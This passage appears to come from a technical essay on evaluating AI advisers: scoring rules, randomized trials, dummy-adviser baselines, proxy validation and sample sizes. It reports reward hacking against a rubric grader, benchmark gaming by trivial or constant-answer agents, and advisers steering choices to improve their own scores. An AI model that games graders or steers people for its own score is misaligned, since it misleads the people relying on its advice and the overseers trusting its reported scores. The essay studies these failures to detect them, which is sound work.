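where m is the value the adviser forecasts for the recommended option and u is the value the person ends up with. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an honest adviser expects 0.125 for recommending the job and 0.031 for recommending staying. With those values, the reward is exactly half the one that Damani and colleagues used in training, except that the person's success takes the place of the right answer.

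Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a scoring scheme never rewards bad recommendations, it can reward honesty about the recommended option's expected value but not about the chance of a particular outcome. Under such a scheme, an adviser could rightly recommend a job and misstate the employer's risk of bankruptcy without penalty.

Boeken and colleagues avoid part of this limit by scoring the adviser on the asker's result plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two options. In the job example the difference is 0.25, so with a bonus of up to 0.20 the adviser would never gain by steering the asker towards staying. But the scorer would have to know the difference in advance to set the bonus, and would then have little need for the advice.

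These schemes assume that the person follows the recommendation and can put a number on how well things went. A company choosing between investments can come close to that. Someone choosing a job can measure the salary, but has no agreed way to add in the hours, the stress and the people.

Some advisers already have a stake that conflicts with the asker's interests, such as a recruiter who earns a commission if the asker takes the job, whatever happens afterwards. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study advisers who are rewarded both for accuracy and for getting a "yes". Their solution is to expect exaggeration and set a higher bar. Suppose the asker wants to accept only if the chance of success is at least 0.75, and a "yes" is worth 0.04 Brier points to the recruiter. The asker should then accept only at a stated 0.95. A recruiter who believes the chance is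 0.75 or more will exaggerate to 0.95, because the expected Brier penalty for doing so is at most 0.20² = 0.04, and one who believes it is lower won't. The asker makes the right choice but can't take the 0.95 literally, and has to know how much the commission matters to the recruiter to set the bar.

#### Scoring advisers against each other

Hudson keeps the ordinary proper score but uses at least two advisers. Each adviser's result is their own score minus the others' average. Steering the asker to a more predictable option helps all the advisers equally, so nobody gains an advantage.

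Suppose two advisers both say 0.20 for the job, and the asker stays. Their scores are equal, so each has a result of zero. If one switches to the honest 0.50, and the asker goes by the more favourable forecast for each option, the asker takes the job. The honest adviser expects a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the other's 0.34. Hudson proves that when no adviser can do better by changing only their own forecasts, the asker takes the best option and the forecasts for it are honest. Forecasts for the rejected options can still be somewhat wrong.

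In the preprint of the paper, Hudson (2024) trained small models in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes and deliberately let them benefit from influencing a simulated person's choice of action. Models with an ordinary score became good at predicting the outcome of whichever action the person took but worse at predicting the outcomes of the others, and the person's results stopped improving. Under joint scoring, both the forecasts and the results kept improving.

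The proof assumes that all the advisers have the same information. Chen and colleagues give an example of what can happen when they don't. An earlier forecast gives solar power a 2/3 chance of being profitable and wind power a 2/5 chance. The company pays a new adviser for improving on that forecast. The new adviser agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the adviser is honest, the company picks wind and the adviser earns nothing. If the adviser claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar and the adviser is rewarded for correcting the solar forecast. Under joint scoring, an adviser who knew more than a rival about just one option would face the same temptation.

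For chatbots, this is still the easiest fix to try, because a scorer can put the same question to two models at little cost. The scorer has to ask for a forecast for every option, since ordinary answers seldom include them. If both models make the same mistake, they tie at zero and neither is penalized.

### Testing the advice on people

A scorer who can't redesign the incentives can test whether the advice helps. The cleanest method is to randomise who receives the advice and let recipients make their own choices. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an AI well-being coach this way in a six-week trial with college students.

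Such a trial can reveal something about the option each person didn't take. Suppose that 20% of people would take the start-up job without advice and 40% would take it with advice. If the chances of success are 0.50 and 0.25 as before, the success rate is 0.30 without advice and 0.35 with it. Dividing the difference of 0.05 by the extra 20% who took the job gives 0.25, which matches the gap between the two honest forecasts. The calculation assumes that the advice affects success only through the choice, and that it doesn't deter anyone who would otherwise have taken the job.

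The drawback is that the trial would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.30 and 0.35. Its results would also depend on how persuasive the advice is, not just how good it is. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed chatbot users over several sessions and found that people with either of two personalised versions were at first less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people with the standard one. A trial should therefore record what people did as well as how things turned out.

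The scorer can test the hedges themselves by randomly telling some people "you would probably regret staying" and others "you would almost certainly regret staying". If the stronger wording persuades more people to leave but they end up no better off, it was too strong for at least some of them.

Without a trial, the scorer can compare people who took similar jobs with people who turned them down. This is easier but much less reliable, because the two groups differ in more than their choice. Suppose that savings raise someone's chance of success from 30% to 60%, and that taking the job makes no difference. Half of all askers have savings, and 80% of those take the job, compared with 20% of the rest. The success rate is then 54% among people who took the job and 36% among those who stayed, so the job wrongly appears to help. Comparing only people with similar savings would remove this bias,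 but not bias from anything the scorer doesn't know about, such as an asker's confidence or a worried spouse.

People also drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them again about a year later. The researchers corrected statistically for the losses, but these corrections depend on assumptions about the people who didn't reply. The researchers also didn't assign participants to use chatbots more or less, so people who were already becoming lonelier may have started using them more.

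The scorer can avoid all this by scoring only what the advice can't change. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) calls this condition action-neutrality. The claim about the seed round meets it, because the round happened before the advice. The claim about raising again nearly meets it, unless the asker would be an important hire, but the claim about regret doesn't.

A decision made before anyone reads the advice also meets the condition. A scorer could describe past askers to the adviser, say which option each one took, and ask for a forecast of how it went. Some took the job and others stayed, so this tests both kinds of forecast, and the adviser can't influence anyone's choice. It doesn't show that the people who stayed would have had the same results as those who left if they had left too. An adviser who expects only such tests could also take less care over live advice.

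### Why satisfaction is a weak outcome

Asking people later whether they are happy with the advice is a poor substitute for forecasts, because they know only how their own choice went. In the job example, an asker who stayed because of the false 0.20 and got a pay rise would be grateful to the adviser who halved their chances. Another who took the job on honest advice and failed might be bitter.

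Advice can also affect how people later judge their choice. Someone told that they would regret staying has a reason to feel good about leaving. Hudson similarly objects to rewarding advisers based on results, because an outcome can change what a person values or their ability to report it. An adviser rewarded for satisfaction could do well by encouraging people to want less, or by praising whatever they chose.

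Ratings may rise for reasons that have little to do with quality. In *Tailored to you*, people found the chatbot slightly more useful with each session, whether or not it was personalised. The advice may have improved, or people may just have become used to the chatbot.

Missing replies add more doubt. If 37% of askers answer a follow-up survey, as in the Character.AI study, and 80% of those are satisfied, the satisfied share of all askers could be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

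Satisfaction is more informative in a randomised trial, where both groups answer the same questions at the same time. The questions should be about the person's life, not the adviser, and someone unconnected with the adviser should ask them. Even then, the scorer should also collect facts that the adviser's pleasant manner can't improve, such as income, hours worked and whether the person is looking for another job.

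## Testing the scoring scheme before relying on it

In 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a particular district of the central or eastern United States. He was right 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have been right 98.2% of the time by forecasting "no tornado" every time. In *The Finley Affair*, Murphy (1996) dates the start of serious work on scoring forecasts to the argument that followed.

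Gilbert's imaginary forecaster was a dummy adviser, a fixed, uninformed strategy that a scorer uses to test a scoring scheme. Dummies still expose weak tests. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), an AI agent that does nothing passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks in the benchmark τ-bench. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every request and still won 86.5% of its comparisons on a popular chatbot test.

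### Running dummy advisers through the scheme

To test a scheme for job advice, the scorer can write a few questions about an imaginary start-up and assign a true chance to each. An informed, honest adviser states exactly those chances. The scorer then compares that adviser's expected score with the scores of five dummies:

- One answers "it depends" every time, which readers take as 0.50.
- One always states the base rate. Here 60% of the answers are expected to be "yes", so it says 0.60.
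- One makes only trivial claims, such as "start-ups carry some risk", at 0.99.
- One repeats the conventional view, which here is the average forecast of a panel of investors.
- One makes only claims that nobody can settle, such as "the firm will find its feet when the time is right".

An adviser who says q when the true chance is p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The table applies this formula to the honest adviser and to the three dummies whose replies give a probability for each question.

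| Question | True chance | Honest adviser | "It depends" (0.50) | Base rate (0.60) | Conventional view | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the firm closed a seed round? | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Will it still exist in a year? | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Will it raise again within 18 months? | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Will it double its staff within a year? | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
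| Will a bigger firm buy it within three years? | 0.15 | 0.1275 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.157 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.174 |

We compare three complete schemes. Scheme A averages the Brier scores of whatever claims an adviser makes, leaving out those that can't be settled. Scheme B fixes the five questions in advance and replaces any missing forecast with 0.50. Scheme C does the same but measures the squared distance from the investors' average forecast, because the outcomes aren't known yet. Lower scores are better in all three.

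| Adviser | Scheme A | Scheme B | Scheme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and honest | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.017 |
| "It depends" | No score | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Base rate | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Trivial claims | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Conventional view | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0 |
| Claims nobody can settle | No score | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The Scheme C figures come from the same probabilities. The honest adviser's probabilities differ from the investors' by 0.05, 0, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05, so the average squared distance is 0.085/5 = 0.017. For a constant 0.50, the average is (0.16 + 0.09 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.09)/5 = 0.07, and for a constant 0.60, it is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.16)/5 = 0.06.

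The scorer should reject any scheme in which a dummy beats the informed, honest adviser. Scheme A fails because a dummy can win by making trivial claims, as expected from the padding calculation. It also gives no score to an adviser with no settled claims. If a program recorded that empty average as zero, it would rank the two advisers without settled claims first.

Scheme C fails because an adviser can get the best possible score by repeating the investors' view. It therefore doesn't measure accuracy, but the scorer can still report it as agreement with experts, which may be the best score available for the recommendation to take the job. Only Scheme B passes, and it can't be used until the outcomes are known.

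A dummy adviser may outscore a real one through no fault of the scheme. On SimpleQA, always declining outscored leading models because they answered too many questions wrongly. But the comparison means little unless the penalty for declining suits the asker.

When a dummy exposes a fault, two criteria from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) help locate it. A test has task validity if succeeding at the task requires the skill in question, and outcome validity if the grader passes only those who succeeded. Under Scheme A, trivial claims win without any knowledge of the firm, so the test lacks task validity. If a grader accepted "it depends" as a correct forecast, the test would lack outcome validity.

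After each repair, the scorer should run all the dummies again. Gilbert's own repair subtracted the successes that luck alone would bring:

(hits − lucky hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − lucky hits)

Finley had 28 hits, 23 misses and 72 false alarms. He forecast 100 tornadoes and 51 occurred, so luck would have given him about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. Subtracting these from both his hits and the total of 123 gives a score of 26.2/121.2, or 0.216. Always saying "no tornado" scores zero. M. H. Doolittle proposed another correction, but Murphy notes that it gives a perfect score of 1 to a forecaster who is wrong every time. It is therefore worth adding a dummy adviser that always says the opposite of what it believes.

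### Checking the proxy against known answers

Dummy advisers can show that a proxy is easy to game, but not whether it ranks real advisers correctly. To test the ranking, the scorer keeps a set of questions whose answers are already on record or will arrive soon, scores several real advisers on those questions using both the proxy and the outcomes, and compares the two rankings. The advisers must not have seen the answers.

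Suppose outcomes rank five advisers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the proxy ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. With d as the difference between an adviser's two ranks and n as the number of advisers, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80

That looks good, but with only five advisers a worthless proxy would do at least as well about once in 15 tries. The check needs more advisers, or at least several separate sets of questions.

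In a larger check, *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) compared scores computed without outcomes to the true Brier scores of more than 1,000 people who forecast over 100 political events. The two sets of scores matched closely.

If the scorer plans to reward advisers by proxy, a better test is whether the reward improves their forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that compared three groups. The proxy group was rewarded for predicting superforecasters' forecasts, the outcome group competed for prizes based on outcomes, and the lottery group could win prizes only by lottery. The questions were about things such as oil prices and the weather less than four weeks ahead. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the proxy group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which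 used each person's full range of estimates, the proxy group did slightly worse than the outcome group but still beat the lottery group.

Karger and colleagues then used a version of the method to estimate how many deaths various US policies would prevent during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody can observe the same country in the same year both with and without a mask mandate, so they had to judge the method by its results on questions about oil prices and weather.

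#### Why a good result may not carry over

A proxy's performance can change even from one set of answerable questions to another. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested logical consistency as a proxy. If a model gives the firm a 0.70 chance of raising again and a 0.50 chance of not raising again, we can tell that at least one number is wrong without waiting 18 months. The table shows the correlation between models' inconsistency and their Brier scores on two question sets. A correlation of 1 would make consistency a perfect guide to accuracy.

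| Consistency check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same chance | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The first check looked useful on the forecasting sites, but on the news questions, the models that did better on it tended to forecast slightly worse. A scorer who had tested it only on the forecasting sites would have missed this. A forecaster who always says 50% passes both the first and second checks perfectly.

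Forecasts can become perfectly consistent but less accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with forecasts by GPT-5.1 and had a language model reconcile those that contradicted each other. Without special training, the model removed every contradiction they measured, but the Brier score got 4.0% worse. A model they trained on both outcomes and consistency left some contradictions but improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

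Questions that never resolve differ from the test set in ways that matter. They provide no feedback to correct a panel's opinions about regret, and they may cover different subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews forecasts of AI performance on three benchmarks. Superforecasters gave the results that occurred probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while subject experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. On those questions, a panel chosen for its excellent general record would have been a worse proxy than a panel of subject experts.

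The scorer can narrow the gap between test questions and unresolvable ones by matching them in subject, time span and wording, and by comparing the proxy's results on questions that resolve early and late. If the rank correlation between proxy and true scores falls from 0.8 at three months to 0.4 at 18 months, there is little reason to trust the proxy for predictions of lifelong regret. Recommendations themselves have no true ranking, so no test set can validate the proxy for them.

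### How many claims the comparison needs

Suppose 70% of a set of claims are true, and one adviser says 0.70 for each while another says 0.90. The first is calibrated and should score better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, and comparing two advisers claim by claim works equally well.

When a claim is true, the second adviser's Brier score minus the first's is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. When it is false, the difference is 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32. So

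average difference = 0.70 × (−0.08) + 0.30 × 0.32 = 0.04

standard deviation = 0.40 × √(0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 0.1833

The 0.40 is the distance between the two possible differences. Over n independent claims, the standard error of the average is 0.1833/√n. For the expected gap of 0.04 to equal two standard errors,

n = (2 × 0.1833 / 0.04)² ≈ 84

If the advisers had judged separate sets of claims, each would have needed 420 claims, because chance variation in one set wouldn't cancel chance variation in the other. Smaller differences take far more data. Telling 0.70 from 0.80 requires 336 independent claims even when both advisers judge the same ones.

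Claims in one answer are rarely independent, since a single misjudgement about the firm can spoil several of them. Let each answer have m claims, let the score difference on each claim have variance σ², and let any two differences in the same answer have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

If the m claims in an answer were independent, the variance of their sum would be mσ², so the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(m − 1). This factor is called the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes it to the statistician Leslie Kish. With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2. The scorer then needs 84 × 2.2 ≈ 185 claims, from 37 answers.

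Even that sample size is a bare minimum, because when the expected gap is exactly two standard errors, the measured gap will fall below two about half the time by chance. For an 80% chance of measuring a gap of at least two standard errors, the test needs about 373 claims, from 75 answers. *GYROval* also cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for estimating standard errors from grouped data, so 37 answers, each counted as one group, are too few.

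Ignoring the grouping can make the standard error much too small. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Longer answers help little, because when the correlation between claims in an answer is 0.3, even an endless answer carries no more information than 3.3 independent claims. The scorer should instead collect more answers about different firms.

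Claims about different firms can still be related, though, because the firms share a market. The questions used to weight experts in Cooke's method can be related too. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 such questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can carry more information than about 15 independent questions. In Calleo's simulations, the usual test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it treated related questions as independent, although it should have rejected 5%. One market surprise could likewise make an honest adviser look incompetent on dozens of claims at once.

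*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. Few collections of scored advice are that large, so close rankings should usually be treated as ties.

### Changing the wording

A good scheme gives the same advice the same score however it is worded. The scorer can ask "Should I join this start-up?" and "Would it be sensible to take this job?", and check whether the adviser gives the same probabilities. They can also replace "it will probably raise more money" with "it is likely to raise more money" in a finished answer and have the grader score it again. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports that hedges alone changed many verdicts, and warns that people may use and interpret hedges differently in other languages and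 cultures. Translated advice therefore needs a separate test.

But a scheme could pass by ignoring the answer altogether. In January 2026, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, examined ten ways of measuring a language model's confidence, using 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They measured three things:

- Robustness is high if confidence stays the same across ten wordings of the instructions.
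- Stability is high if answers with the same meaning get the same confidence.
- Sensitivity is high if answers with different meanings get different confidence.

Most methods did very well on robustness and stability and badly on sensitivity. When models gave their confidence in words or numbers, robustness was 0.99 and stability 1.00 on a set of science questions, but sensitivity was only 0.03. Such a model might give an 85% chance that the firm will raise again and, on another run, an 85% chance that it won't.

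Ordinary scores can look respectable even when an estimator ignores the answer it is assessing. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that had access to each question's difficulty but did not use the answer. Its calibration error was 0.01, its discrimination 0.83 and its Brier score 0.17, but its sensitivity to the answer was zero.

The scorer should therefore also make changes that ought to alter the score. If "it will probably raise again" becomes "it probably won't raise again" and the firm does raise, the Brier score should increase from 0.09 to 0.49. Xia and colleagues varied only the instructions, not the questions, which were factual and in English, so their high robustness figures are weak evidence of how an adviser would react to a reworded personal dilemma.

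When a test asks each question in ten wordings, the scorer should average the scores across wordings first and then compute the standard error across questions, because the answers to different wordings of one question aren't independent. If rewording the questions moves an adviser's average by 0.03 and the gap to the next adviser is 0.02, the ranking depends on the wording.

### Reporting mixed scores

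A finished assessment of job advice will usually mix outcomes with proxies. Averaging them into one number hides what the advisers did. Take two advisers with these invented results, where lower is better:

| Basis of the score | Adviser A | Adviser B | Base-rate dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, 375 claims from 75 answers | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Distance from the panel's forecasts, 100 claims | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
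| Plain average of the two | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.15 |

The average gives A and B the same score. The separate rows suggest that A knows things the panel doesn't, while B mostly follows expert opinion and does less well where the truth is available. The two scales also differ, since a perfect forecaster can reach zero distance from a panel but can't reach a Brier score of zero on uncertain events. A single total would also let an adviser make up for poor forecasts by copying the panel, which is much easier than forecasting well.

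Each row should include its standard error, coverage, share of void claims and the best dummy's result. A proxy's row should also include the proxy's rank correlation with outcomes on the test set. Where the rows disagree, readers can decide which matters more. The recommendation will have only a panel row, and leaving the space beside it empty is more honest than filling it with a number taken from the funding claims.

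### Checking again after training

All these tests cover only the advisers that existed at the time. A model later trained to raise its score may exploit weaknesses that no earlier adviser had. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to pass particular consistency checks. The adjusted forecasts did better on those checks, but they weren't reliably better on other checks or more accurate, although consistency had tracked accuracy well among the unadjusted models.

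In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, by rewarding it for meeting rubric criteria on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers, but their grades weren't used in training. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply while the other graders' scores levelled off. At every checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just started to mark as met. On medical questions, the share of these that all three other graders rejected grew from 39% to 65%.

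The grader often passed an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. For example, an adviser might get credit for "says the next round is uncertain and gives a probability" without giving a probability. A stronger training grader cut the share of wrongly credited medical criteria to between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Even with this grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

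*Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why it helps to grade every checkpoint with two judges. A judge that is always too generous shifts its curve up by a constant amount, but a fixed bias can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. When the scores move in opposite directions, the model is probably learning to score well with the training judge in particular. The second judge can be wrong too, so the scorer still needs some real outcomes. In the medical experiment with GPT-4o-mini, scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, peaked at step 200 of training and then lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, but the training score did not show the decline.

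After training, the scorer should repeat the proxy check with questions, graders and readers that the developer hasn't used. The scorer should also read the answers whose scores rose most and build a new dummy around any suspicious habit. For example, if the trained adviser now opens every reply with "funding is never guaranteed", the scorer should test the scheme on a dummy that says only those words.
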